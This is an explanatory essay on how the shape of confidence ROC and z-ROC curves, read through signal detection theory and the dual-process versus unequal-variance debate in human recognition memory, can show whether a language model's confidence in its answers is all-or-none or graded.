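# What the Shape of Confidence ROC Curves Can Show About How Language Models Know What They Know

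## How a confidence ROC is drawn and what its shape means

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When it answers factual questions, most measures of its confidence tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Its self-knowledge, the ability to tell what it knows from what it does not, depends on this difference. What kind of signal produces the difference is an open question. The signal could be all-or-none, meaning that the network either retrieves the fact or fails to, and any intermediate confidence is guesswork. It could be graded, with more or less evidence behind each answer and no threshold at which knowing begins. It could also be all-or-none for some answers and graded for others.

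Memory researchers have argued over the same alternatives in people since the 1960s. In their standard experiment, a person studies a list of words, then sees those words mixed with new ones and says which are old. The dual-process model of Yonelinas (2001) adds all-or-none recollection to a graded sense of familiarity. Its main rival, the unequal-variance model, has a single graded signal that varies more for studied words than for new ones. Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, and Wixted (2007), in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory*, grants that both models describe them accurately. Small features of the curves therefore matter a lot, and it helps to know how they arise.

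### Signal, noise and the criterion

The ROC is part of signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s. The theory covers any task that involves distinguishing two kinds of case, one called signal and the other noise. The examples in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, include old and new words, and guilty and innocent defendants. With a language model, right answers can be the signal and wrong answers the noise.

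Each case has a value on an evidence variable, such as how familiar a word feels in a memory test. Studied words feel more familiar on average, but some left little trace in memory and some new words happen to seem familiar, so the two distributions overlap. The respondent picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and says yes to every case above it. The hit rate is the share of signal cases (here, studied words) above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise cases (new words) above it.

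Stanislaw and Todorov take noise values with a mean of 0 and signal values with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A criterion at 0.5 then gives a hit rate of .9332 and a false-alarm rate of .3085. Both rates fall as the criterion gets stricter. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the distributions overlap less, which the theory calls greater sensitivity.

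The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. To recover it from the two rates, researchers use the z transformation, which turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion below it: z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. The formula, in the notation of Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, is

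d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

In the example, z(.9332) is 1.5 and z(.3085) is −0.5, so d′ is 2, as expected. The formula holds only if both distributions are normal and equally spread out.

*Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly a single pair of rates can mislead when those assumptions fail. In its example, Tim and John each look at 1,000 old and 1,000 new objects. Tim says "old" to 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones, while John says it to 800 and 150. This gives a d′ of 1.28 for Tim and 1.88 for John, and John also scores higher on the other common measures. But Brady and colleagues built the data so that Tim has the better memory. If Tim had been as cautious as John, he would have had 850 hits and 100 false alarms, better than John on both. Only a record of how strong each memory was, in addition to the yes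 or no answers, could show this.

A criterion differs from a threshold, although machine-learning papers often call both "thresholds". A criterion is a cut-off on confidence that whoever reads the confidence can put anywhere. A threshold is a boundary between discrete internal states, such as "retrieved" and "not retrieved", with nothing in between. In the high-threshold theories that Brady and colleagues describe, a memory is either fully there or absent, so there are no weak memories. If the internal state instead varies continuously, like a dial, it has no threshold, but one can still set a criterion on it.

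### From confidence ratings to a curve

Confidence ratings provide several criteria from a single test. Suppose a language model answers 200 questions, 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and each answer has a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

| Confidence rating | Right answers (signal) | Wrong answers (noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 7 |
| 4 | 21 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 28 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 |

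The strictest criterion includes only answers rated 5. These are 50 of the 100 right answers and 7 of the 100 wrong ones, so the hit rate is .50 and the false-alarm rate is .07. Relaxing the criterion to 4 or higher adds 21 right answers and 14 wrong ones, which raises the hit rate to .71 and the false-alarm rate to .21. Repeating this for each lower rating and converting each rate to a z score gives the following values.

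| Accept ratings of | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit) | z(false alarm) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .50 | .07 | 0.00 | −1.48 | 1.48 |
| 4 or higher | .71 | .21 | 0.55 | −0.81 | 1.36 |
| 3 or higher | .85 | .42 | 1.04 | −0.20 | 1.24 |
| 2 or higher | .95 | .70 | 1.64 | 0.52 | 1.12 |

The ROC plots hit rate (vertical) against false-alarm rate (horizontal). It rises from the bottom left, where the criterion is so strict that it accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. A signal with no information about correctness would give the diagonal. The z-ROC plots the z scores of these rates instead. Five ratings give four points that depend on the data, because the most lenient criterion accepts everything and always gives the point (1, 1).

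In this example, d′ falls from 1.48 to 1.12 as the criterion relaxes, although the answers and their ratings stay the same. With equal spreads, d′ would have stayed constant. *Rating Experiment* (Tan and Pizlo, 2005) gives a recognition example in which the d′ values are 0.91, 0.88, 0.91, 0.90 and 1.05, close to constant except for the last.

Maniscalco and Lau distinguish two tasks. A type-1 ROC shows how well a respondent distinguishes two kinds of item set by the experimenter, such as studied and new words. A type-2 ROC shows how well the respondent's confidence distinguishes its own correct answers from its errors. The hypothetical language model above has a type-2 ROC, but the memory theories were developed around type-1 curves, and this difference matters when applying those theories to language models.

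### Why two normal distributions give a straight line

The four z-ROC points lie almost exactly on a line. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let the evidence for signal cases have mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, let the evidence for noise cases have mean μₙ and standard deviation σₙ, and let both be normal. For a criterion at c, the share of each distribution above c depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above c:

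z(hit rate) = (μₛ − c) / σₛ

z(false-alarm rate) = (μₙ − c) / σₙ

The second equation gives c = μₙ − σₙ · z(false-alarm rate). Putting this into the first removes the criterion altogether:

z(hit rate) = (μₛ − μₙ) / σₛ + (σₙ / σₛ) · z(false-alarm rate)

This is a straight line whose slope is the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation, and whose intercept is the distance between the means in signal standard deviations. A least-squares line through the four points of the example has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of 1.21. Under the normal model, the evidence for right answers therefore has a standard deviation about 1.22 times that for wrong answers (1 / 0.82) and a mean about 1.48 noise standard deviations higher (1.21 / 0.82).

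A slope of 1 means equal spread, and d′ summarises the whole curve only in that case. The psychologist John Swets preferred measures that allow the slope to vary, because observed z-ROCs were straight but had different slopes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a typical slope of about 0.8 for human recognition memory. A z-ROC slope below 1 makes the ordinary ROC lopsided, with a steep rise at the left and an early flattening.

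The ROC depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the cases. Replacing each probability with its logarithm, or applying any other transformation that preserves the order, leaves the curve unchanged. A straight z-ROC therefore means that some order-preserving transformation would make both distributions normal at once. The slope compares their spreads on that transformed scale, which may differ from the ratio of standard deviations in the raw confidence values.

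Curvature in the z-ROC is evidence against a pair of normal distributions, and a simple switch produces it. Suppose the network retrieves the fact behind 60 of the 100 right answers and gives all of these top confidence. The other 40 right answers are lucky guesses, the 100 wrong answers are unlucky ones, and confidence in a guess has nothing to do with its luck. A criterion that lets through a share F of the wrong answers then lets through the same share of the lucky guesses, so

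hit rate = .60 + .40 × F.

With all-or-none retrieval, the ordinary ROC is a straight line from (0, .60) to (1, 1). The z-ROC bends upward, with an average slope of 0.14 between false-alarm rates of .01 and .20 and 0.67 between .50 and .80. The bend is milder in the dual-process model, which adds a graded signal when retrieval fails. The straight ROC depends on the assumption that retrieved answers always get top confidence. If their ratings vary, all-or-none retrieval can produce a curved ROC too.

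### What the area leaves out

Most work on language models reduces the curve to the area under it, the AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In memory research, the same area is the accuracy a person would reach when picking the old item from a pair of one old and one new. Brady and colleagues put Tim at 87.8% on such a test and John at 78.9%, so the area ranks the two correctly, whereas d′ calculated from a single pair of rates did not.

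For ranking it is a good measure, and it needs no assumption about the distributions. The four points of the example, joined by straight segments to the corners, enclose an area of .81. Two normal distributions would give a smooth curve with a slightly larger area, which follows from the intercept *a* and slope *b* of the z-ROC:

AUROC = Φ( a / √(1 + b²) ),

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a z score back into a proportion. With an intercept of 1.21 and a slope of 0.82 this comes to .83.

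Since the formula has two inputs and one output, very different curves can have the same area. The table lists hit rates for three curves with an area of exactly .80: two normal distributions with equal spread (intercept 1.19), two normal distributions with a z-ROC slope of 0.6 (intercept 0.98), and the switch with 60% retrieval.

| False-alarm rate | Equal spread, slope 1 | Wider signal, slope 0.6 | Switch with guessing |
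|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | .13 | .34 | .60 |
| .05 | .32 | .50 | .62 |
| .20 | .64 | .68 | .68 |
| .50 | .88 | .84 | .80 |
| .80 | .98 | .93 | .92 |

The curves cross somewhere above a false-alarm rate of .20 and differ greatly to the left of that point. A user willing to accept at most 1% of wrong answers would keep 13% of the right answers under the first curve and 60% under the third. The AUROC does not show this difference, nor does it distinguish an all-or-none signal (a switch) from a graded one (a dial).

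Real language models can also have ROCs with similar areas but different shapes. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know*, drew type-2 ROCs for two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B on the TriviaQA set of trivia questions. The version trained to follow instructions had an AUROC of .833 and a z-ROC slope of 0.905. The base version, without that training, had an AUROC of .847 and a slope of 1.182. The difference in slope indicates that the evidence varies more for right answers in the instruction-trained version and more for wrong answers in the base version.

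The AUROC also does not depend on the position of the criterion or on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Cacioli imagines one language model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, and another that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first has near-perfect calibration but an AUROC of .5, because its confidence never varies. The second is overconfident on average but has an AUROC of 1.

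### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A confidence ROC is calculated the same way from any number that ranks answers by confidence. In studies of people, researchers mostly have to rely on ratings. With a language model, they can choose among several candidates for the evidence variable, and these differ enough that the choice affects the curve.

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability the network gave to its own answer while writing it. Longer answers get lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so Cacioli uses the average log-probability per token, (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens), for an answer of L tokens. Dividing the result into eight bins then gives something like a rating scale. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the probabilities of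 the letters A to D, rescales them to add up to one, and uses the largest. The answer log-probability is finely graded, which makes it suitable for studying the curve's shape, but fluent wording raises it whether or not the content is correct.

Researchers can also show a language model its own answer and ask whether that answer is true. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) then computes confidence as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), using the probabilities of the two possible replies. The approach goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which, according to *Certainty robustness* (2026), found that sufficiently large language models could predict to some extent when they were right. A companion measure, the probability that "I know this", applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. *How LLMs Detect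 and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates it from the consistency of repeated answers.

Stated confidence can be collected without access to the model's probabilities. The prompt asks for a number, or for a phrase from a list. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The replies bunch together, which makes the shape of the ROC hard to judge. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of replies on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on three round numbers. A curve drawn from such data has only two or three points with many answers behind them, and any two points fit a straight line.

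Agreement across samples is the share of replies that match the answer when a language model is asked the same question many times. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 samples as an example. The number of samples limits the number of ROC points, so three samples allow only four levels of agreement and three points. Agreement is also misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time.

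A probe is a simple classifier that predicts correctness from the network's internal activations. The probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. This function pushes large positive sums towards 1 and large negative sums towards 0, so a histogram of probe scores can look all-or-nothing even when the underlying sum varies smoothly. The ROC curve is unaffected because the logistic function preserves the order of the scores. But unlike the other signals, a probe has to be trained on examples of right and wrong answers, so its curve reflects that training as well as the network.

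These signals are not interchangeable. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the direction a correctness probe reads inside the network was almost perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. It is also unsettled which signal best tracks correctness. On 50 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found a rank correlation with correctness of .31 for agreement, .21 for stated confidence and .19 for P(True), but the differences were within the margins of error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order on 100 TriviaQA questions. For the two language models tested, stated confidence had AUROCs of .956 and .937, while agreement across three samples had AUROCs of .765 and .790. But the models made only nine and eight errors,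 so each error moves the false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points or more, and a z-ROC slope based on so few errors would mean very little.

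## The case for an all-or-none component

The simplest all-or-none account of recognition is the high-threshold model, which works like the switch with guessing described earlier. A studied word crosses the threshold with probability R, and no new word ever crosses it (hence "high"). If the person guesses "old" on a share g of the words below it, then

hit rate = R + (1 − R) × g

false-alarm rate = g.

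This gives a straight ROC from (0, R) to (1, 1). Solving the equations for R gives (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate). Since R depends on memory and not on willingness to guess, this value should be the same at every criterion.

Yonelinas (2001), in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, had 18 students study words and later rate old and new words from 1 (sure the word was new) to 6 (sure it was old). The first two columns show the average rates for words studied with full attention. The last column shows the R calculated from those rates under the high-threshold model.

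| Accept ratings of | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | .49 | .02 | .48 |
| 5 or higher | .65 | .05 | .63 |
| 4 or higher | .76 | .13 | .72 |
| 3 or higher | .84 | .28 | .78 |
| 2 or higher | .92 | .56 | .82 |

The implied R climbs because the real curve bows upward, while the model's is a straight line. As Yonelinas (1999) recounts in *Recognition Memory ROCs and the Dual-Process Signal-Detection Model*, Murdock reported curved recognition ROCs in 1965, and they contradicted threshold models popular at the time. (They do so only if detected words always get the top rating, and defenders of discrete states deny that they always do.) Theories of graded memory strength then became dominant. But in 1992 Ratcliff, Sheu and Gronlund found that recognition ROCs are almost always asymmetric as well as curved, and several leading strength theories could not produce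 the asymmetry.

### Recollection on top of familiarity

Yonelinas's solution, which dates from 1994, was to keep the threshold and replace the guessing with something better. A person who recollects a detail of the study episode, such as where a word appeared or what thought it prompted, calls the word old with high confidence. When recollection fails, the person falls back on familiarity. Familiarity is graded, and it varies equally for old and new words. With the criterion c measured from the average familiarity of new words, the dual-process model is

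hit rate = R + (1 − R) × Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c).

The effect of R is easier to see if one rearranges the first equation:

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c) + R × [1 − Φ(d′ − c)].

The first term is the hit rate from familiarity alone. The second is the increase in that rate from recollection, which equals R times the share of old words that familiarity alone would miss.

Estimates from an experiment show how the lift changes the curve. In *Aging Selectively Impairs Recollection in Recognition Memory for Pictures*, Howard, Bessette-Symons and colleagues (2006) tested 43 young adults on travel photographs and estimated averages of R = .30 and d′ = .55. Putting these values into the equations at the young adults' false-alarm rates gives the following.

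| False-alarm rate | Familiarity alone | Lift from recollection | Predicted hit rate | Observed hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .08 | .20 | .24 | .44 | .42 |
| .17 | .34 | .20 | .54 | .54 |
| .29 | .50 | .15 | .65 | .64 |
| .42 | .64 | .11 | .75 | .73 |
| .61 | .80 | .06 | .86 | .85 |

Recollection adds 24 percentage points to the hit rate at the strictest criterion but only 6 at the most lenient, where most old pictures would be accepted on familiarity alone. If the criterion were so strict that no picture was accepted on familiarity, the hit rate would still be .30, so the curve meets the vertical axis at R.

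The uneven lift makes the ROC asymmetrical. With familiarity alone, the curve is symmetrical about the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so it passes through both (.08, .20) and its mirror image, (.80, .92). With R at .30, the curve passes through (.08, .44), whose mirror image is (.56, .92), but at a false-alarm rate of .56 the curve reaches only .83.

The uneven lift also bends the z-ROC. Between neighbouring rows of the table, the slope of the predicted z-ROC rises from .57 to .70, .79 and .85. *Some-or-none recollection* (Onyper, Zhang and Howard, 2009) shows that the slope approaches 0 at the strict end, because the hit rate levels off at R while the false-alarm rate keeps falling. At the lenient end it approaches 1, the slope of familiarity alone. Memory researchers call this shape a U, although the line never turns downward. Compared with a straight line fitted through it, the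 z-ROC is slightly high at both ends and slightly low in the middle.

In *Recollection and Familiarity*, Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues (2010) claim that recollection is "all-or-none" only in the sense that some studied items fall below a threshold where it provides no information to distinguish them from new ones. Familiarity is graded and has no such threshold. They reject the common reading that a person recollects either everything about an event or nothing. People can recollect more or fewer details, and some details are better evidence than others. Variation in the strength of recollection above the threshold does not affect the ROC, provided that recollection leads to confidence at least as high as familiarity does.

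### Accuracy and asymmetry come apart

Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell, in *Recognition Memory*, review evidence that the height and the asymmetry of the ROC can change separately, which would not happen if memory were a single quantity. Repeating the study items raises the ROC but does not change the z-ROC slope. Having people think about a word's meaning, and not just its appearance, raises the ROC and lowers the slope. In the dual-process model, repetition strengthens recollection and familiarity about equally, so their effects on the slope cancel, while thinking about meaning mostly helps recollection. The pattern has exceptions. The review says longer study time acts like repetition, but Glanzer, Kim and colleagues found in 1999 that it made the curve more asymmetric.

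These results rule out any model with a single memory parameter, but not the unequal-variance model, which has a second parameter for the spread of old items. The dual-process model has the advantage of tying the asymmetry to something researchers can measure in other ways. In *Signal-detection, threshold, and dual-process models of recognition memory* (1996), Yonelinas, Dobbins and colleagues asked people whether they remembered studying each item or merely knew that it was old, and used the answers to predict the shapes of the ROCs. In the 2001 experiment, students reported remembering 45% of the words studied with full attention and 29% of those studied during a number task, and estimates of R from the ROCs were almost the same. A sceptic can reply that people say "remember" whenever a memory is strong, and Yonelinas and his co-authors concede that some people say it without being able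 to report any detail, unless the experimenter trains them carefully.

Brain damage provides a test that does not depend on such reports. Patients with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes have great difficulty recollecting events, but their sense of familiarity often survives. Their ROCs should therefore be curved and symmetrical, and Yonelinas and colleagues report that they are. Weak memory alone does not explain the symmetry, because healthy people still produced lopsided curves when a shorter study time lowered their accuracy to the same level. One patient with unusual damage that spared the hippocampus seemed to have lost familiarity but kept recollection, and that patient's ROC was flatter than normal.

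Howard and colleagues looked for a milder form of the same loss in normal ageing. They compared the young adults (average age 24) with 33 older adults (average age 71). Each person judged 1,536 photographs, half of them old. Overall accuracy was similar in the two groups, but R was .30 in the young and .23 in the old. Familiarity was no lower in the older group (.67 against .55, a difference within the margin of error). In the unequal-variance model, the spread of old items relative to new ones was also lower in the older group, at 1.31 against 1.46, so the age difference does not favour either model.

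The z-ROCs of both age groups curved upward, as the dual-process model predicts and the unequal-variance model does not. The dual-process model also fitted individual participants better. Its average misfit (chi-square) was 5.6 in both groups, while the unequal-variance model's was 11.5 for the young and 7.9 for the old. Most studies with words find z-ROCs that are straight or nearly straight. Howard and colleagues used photographs of unfamiliar places, which they suggest are unusually easy to recollect.

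### Straighter curves for pairs and sources

Standard tests with words rarely settle the dispute, because the two models fit their ROCs almost equally well. Of nine experiments that Glanzer and colleagues analysed, only two had z-ROCs with a significant U shape. The averages from the 2001 experiment even bend slightly the other way. Yonelinas points to work by Ratcliff, McKoon and Tindall in which random answers on as few as 5% of trials began to produce such a bend. He may be right, but if a little noise can hide the U shape, the model that predicts it needs a test where the U should be more pronounced.

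The dual-process model predicts that if familiarity is useless for a task, performance depends on recollection alone, and the ROC should be close to the straight line of the high-threshold model. In 1997 Yonelinas had people study pairs of words and then distinguish intact pairs from rearranged ones. Every word in the test was familiar from the study list, so familiarity could contribute little. The ROC for pairs was nearly straight and its z-ROC had a marked U shape, while the ROC for single words was curved as usual. Nobody had previously reported a recognition ROC like the one for pairs, and the unequal-variance model does not allow one. Tests of source memory gave similar results in 1999. People had to say whether a male or a female voice had spoken a word, or where on the screen an item had appeared. By 2010 Yonelinas and colleagues had counted well over 50 published experiments with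 flattened curves.

Another test uses no confidence ratings. A person tries to pick the one old item out of four, then makes a second choice in case the first is wrong. If memory is graded, the old item will sometimes be second in strength, so second choices should beat chance, and people who do well on first choices should also do well on second ones. If recollection either succeeds or fails, a wrong first choice means it failed, and the second choice is a guess. Parks and Yonelinas (2009) found the graded pattern for single items. For pairs, second choices were close to chance and had little relation to first choices.

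This is the strongest evidence for a threshold, because the prediction was risky and the two kinds of test agree.

### Working memory

Yonelinas and others have also applied the model to working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, and three papers published since 2024 add new tests. Recollection here means actively keeping an item in mind. A person sees or hears something, and a moment later judges whether a test stimulus is the same or different. "Same" trials are the signal. Recollection can now help with the noise cases too, because someone who has kept a blue square in mind can be certain that it has turned yellow. The model needs a recollection parameter for each kind of trial:

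hit rate = R(same) + (1 − R(same)) × Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = (1 − R(change)) × Φ(−c).

R(same) lifts the left end of the ROC and pushes the z-ROC slope below 1. R(change) caps the false-alarm rate, because a person who recollects a change will not answer "same" no matter how lenient the criterion is. This cap pushes the slope above 1.

Norris and Yonelinas (2025), in *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms of visual working memory*, used this to predict slopes from what each test required. Participants saw five coloured squares and then took one of three tests. When all five squares reappeared, remembering a single change was enough to answer "different", but a sure "same" required memory for all five. When one colour appeared in the centre of the screen, a single match was enough for "same", but a sure "different" required memory for all five.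 When one square reappeared in its old place, memory for that square was enough for either answer. The predicted slopes were therefore above 1, below 1 and close to 1, respectively. With 23 participants, the observed slopes were 1.56, 0.80 and 1.01. A repeat with 29 participants gave 1.81, 0.85 and 0.82, so the prediction of a slope close to 1 failed in the repeat.

In *Memory's double take*, Norris and Yonelinas (2026) reduced the differences between tests by always showing five squares and asking either whether any had changed or whether any had stayed the same. The slopes for the two tests were 1.55 and 0.70 in the first experiment and 1.57 and 0.56 in the second. In the second experiment, the 28 participants also reported whether they had perceived a specific change or repetition or only sensed one. People who perceived more had higher recollection estimates (correlations of .61 and .75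 in the two tests), and people who discriminated better by sensing had higher familiarity estimates (.78 and .79). Perceiving was not significantly correlated with familiarity, nor was sensing with recollection.

In *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*, Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues (2024) tried to eliminate recollection. In their standard condition, people compared two tones a second apart, and the z-ROC slope was 1.20. A different group heard the tones in opposite ears, 0.3 seconds apart and under white noise. For this group, the slope was 1.0 and estimated recollection did not differ from zero, but familiarity was the same as in the standard condition.

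The ROCs in these studies are all curved, and both teams acknowledge that the unequal-variance model can produce very similar curves. A drop in recollection in the dual-process model corresponds to a drop in the spread of one distribution in the unequal-variance model. The experiments are good evidence that working memory has two separable components, but weak evidence that either component is all-or-none.

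### Curved source ROCs and the some-or-none revision

The main objection concerns source memory, where the evidence for a threshold looked best. Slotnick and Dodson (2005) pointed out that source ROCs are often clearly curved. The curve is hardest for a threshold account to explain when it appears for items that people are most confident they studied. If these items are the recollected ones, and recollection is all-or-none, their source ROC should be straight, but it is curved and close to what two normal distributions with equal spread would give.

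Yonelinas and colleagues reply that source tests do not isolate recollection. Familiarity can also help when one source is more familiar than the other, or when a person has fused an item and its source into a single unit. Researchers have tested this explanation by deliberately varying how much familiarity contributes, rather than only invoking it after seeing a curve. When Yonelinas presented one source five days before the other, so that items from the recent source felt much more familiar, the source ROCs became highly curved. People who learn "cloud" and "lawn" as a compound word for a yard used for sky-gazing also have more curved ROCs than people who read the two words in a sentence. Amnesic patients who have lost recollection but kept familiarity remember fused pairs relatively well and separate pairs badly.

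Slotnick and Dodson also suggested that recollection may be graded but that people sometimes fail to store the source. Yonelinas and colleagues reply that this is in effect a threshold. They are right about the shape of the curve, since the ROC cannot show whether the information was lost at study or at test.

They accept that the threshold can break down. After people studied 200 photographs of very similar suburban houses, their source ROCs were much more curved than usual. Norman and O'Reilly's 2003 neural network simulation of the hippocampus and surrounding cortex had predicted this. The hippocampal part of the network usually either completes a stored pattern or fails, although its designers did not build in a threshold. When the patterns overlap heavily, its output becomes more graded.

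Familiarity does not obviously explain the curve for the most confident items, and Onyper and colleagues note that nobody had shown by calculation that it could. They change the model instead. The standard equation gives every recollected item the highest confidence at any criterion, as if its strength were infinite. Howard and colleagues had already found this implausible: offered a million dollars for every correct "no" and nothing for a correct "yes", people would never say yes, however vivid the memory. In the some-or-none version, recollection still fails completely for some items, but when it succeeds it adds an amount that varies from item to item. In the notation used above, with d′(R) for the average extra strength, the hit rate becomes

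hit rate = R × Φ(d′ + d′(R) − c) + (1 − R) × Φ(d′ − c),

while the false-alarm rate stays the same. If d′(R) is very large, the first term is simply R and the original model returns. If it is small, the z-ROC is nearly straight with a slope below 1, like that of the unequal-variance model.

In Onyper and colleagues' first experiment, the unequal-variance model fitted better than the original dual-process model for 63 of 104 people who studied words, but worse for 72 of 116 who studied travel scenes. The some-or-none model has three parameters, one more than either of these, so they compared it with a combined three-parameter model that can reproduce both. The some-or-none model fitted better for 147 of the 220 people.

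For old-new judgements alone, however, the revised model is mathematically identical to DeCarlo's mixture model, in which studied items come from a strong and a weak graded distribution and neither has to be recollection. The case for recollection therefore depends on the second experiment, in which 150 students rated first whether an item was old and then whether it had appeared on the left or the right. If only recollection carries source information, students should have none for weakly recognised items. Source judgements were no better than chance for items with an old-new rating below about 7 or 8 out of 9, although many of these items could still be told apart from new ones. For the most confident items the source ROC was curved, as Slotnick and Dodson had found and as graded recollection predicts. The revised model therefore keeps the threshold but no longer predicts a straight source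 ROC. Onyper and colleagues allow that a single process might still explain the data.

### Predictions for a language model

Suppose a language model retrieves the fact behind a share R of its right answers, and otherwise relies on how familiar an answer seems. If the equations carry over to judgements of its own answers, its hit rate should level off at R as the criterion becomes stricter. With the values from the young adults above, the hit rate would fall only from .33 to .30 as the false-alarm rate went from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Measuring this range takes many thousands of wrong answers. The ROC should become straighter when familiarity doesn't help, for example when choosing which of four equally famous novelists wrote a certain book. Disrupting retrieval while leaving familiarity intact should make the curve symmetrical, as amnesia does in people. In the some-or-none version, the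 hit rate would not level off, but the model should be at chance on further details of a fact whenever its confidence is below some level. A z-ROC slope above 1, like the 1.182 that Cacioli measured in the base version of Llama-3-8B, does not fit a process that only retrieves right answers. It would require a second process that sometimes recognises a wrong answer as wrong, as people do when they notice that a square has changed colour.

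## The case for a single graded signal

Wixted accepts that people recollect details as well as finding things familiar. He disagrees with Yonelinas about whether recollection has a threshold and how the two kinds of evidence enter a decision. In Wixted's account, both are graded and add up to one overall strength, which the person compares with a criterion. Two normal distributions of strength, one for old items and one for new, then produce the whole ROC, which is lopsided because strength varies more among old items.

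### The unequal-variance model

By convention, new items have a mean strength of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Old items have a mean of d and a standard deviation of σ. For a criterion at c, the unequal-variance model is

hit rate = Φ((d − c) / σ)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c).

It has two memory parameters, the same number as the dual-process model. The z-ROC equation derived earlier becomes

z(hit rate) = d / σ + (1 / σ) × z(false-alarm rate),

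so the slope is 1 / σ. If old items have a standard deviation of 1.25, the slope is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Rouder, Pratte and Morey (2010), in *Latent mnemonic strengths are latent*, illustrate the model with this standard deviation and a mean of 1.5. These values give the following rates.

| Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | z(false alarm) | z(hit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .02 | .34 | −2 | −0.4 |
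| 1 | .16 | .66 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | .50 | .88 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −1 | .84 | .98 | 1 | 2.0 |

Each step down the table lowers the criterion by one standard deviation of the new items but only 0.8 of a standard deviation of the old ones. Because the old items are more spread out, more of them fall far above the new items, which raises the left end of the ROC, and more of them overlap with the new items, which lowers the right end. If the old items had a standard deviation of 1, the first hit rate in the table would be .31 and the last .99.

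A z-ROC slope near 0.8 is one of the more stable results in the field. When Ratcliff, Sheu and Gronlund had people study items for longer or repeatedly in 1992, the intercept rose sharply but the slope stayed at about 0.8, as Yonelinas (1994) recounts. Two large reviews, from 1999 and 2007, found a similar average. The asymmetry could come from averaging over people and items that differ, but Pratte (2010) fitted a model that estimates those differences separately and found that the asymmetry remained.

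### Recollection as part of the signal

If recollection and familiarity vary independently and are both normally distributed, their sum is also normally distributed and the z-ROC stays straight. A faint detail combined with a vague feeling can then produce the same confidence as a strong feeling with no detail. *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* claims in this sense that individual recognition decisions are not "process pure". Wixted and Stretch (2004) had already assumed, in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, that each decision draws on both processes. The single-signal account therefore holds that one signal reaches the decision, though several processes may contribute to it.

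People say they remember a word about as often as the dual-process model estimates that they recollect one, and this account has to explain why. Donaldson proposed in 1996 that a person says "remember" when strength exceeds a strict criterion and "know" when it exceeds only a more lenient one. With criteria at 2 and 1 in the table above, people would say "remember" to 34% of old words and 2% of new ones, and "know" to 31% of old words and 14% of new ones. If the test had equal numbers of old and new words, "remember" responses would be right 94% of the time and "know" responses 70%. This difference would make the two responses look like different kinds of memory, even though the model has only one scale. According to Wixted and Stretch, Dunn showed in 2004 that detection theory fits the findings that others had presented against Donaldson's proposal.

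Wixted and Mickes revised this account in *A Continuous Dual-Process Model of Remember/Know Judgments* (2010). People sometimes recognise a face with complete certainty but cannot place it, so a memory can be strong with very little recollection. In their experiments, "remember" and "know" responses made with equally high confidence were about equally accurate on whether an item was old, but "remember" responses went with better memory for the item's source. Strength alone would not produce that difference. They conclude that people can consult recollection separately if a question calls for it, but use the combined strength to decide whether an item is old. As ordinarily used, the procedure mainly separates strong memories from weak ones, so the "remember" rate is a poor estimate of R.

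*Recollection Is a Continuous Process* tests whether recollection is graded. If it were all-or-none, people should be accurate about an item's source when highly confident and at chance at every lower level of confidence. Instead, accuracy rose gradually with confidence, which agrees with the curved source ROCs described earlier. This result is evidence against the view that recollection always produces top confidence, but it is consistent with the some-or-none version of the dual-process model. In that version, recollection can fail completely, but successful recollections vary in strength, and the mix of successes and failures differs at each level of confidence.

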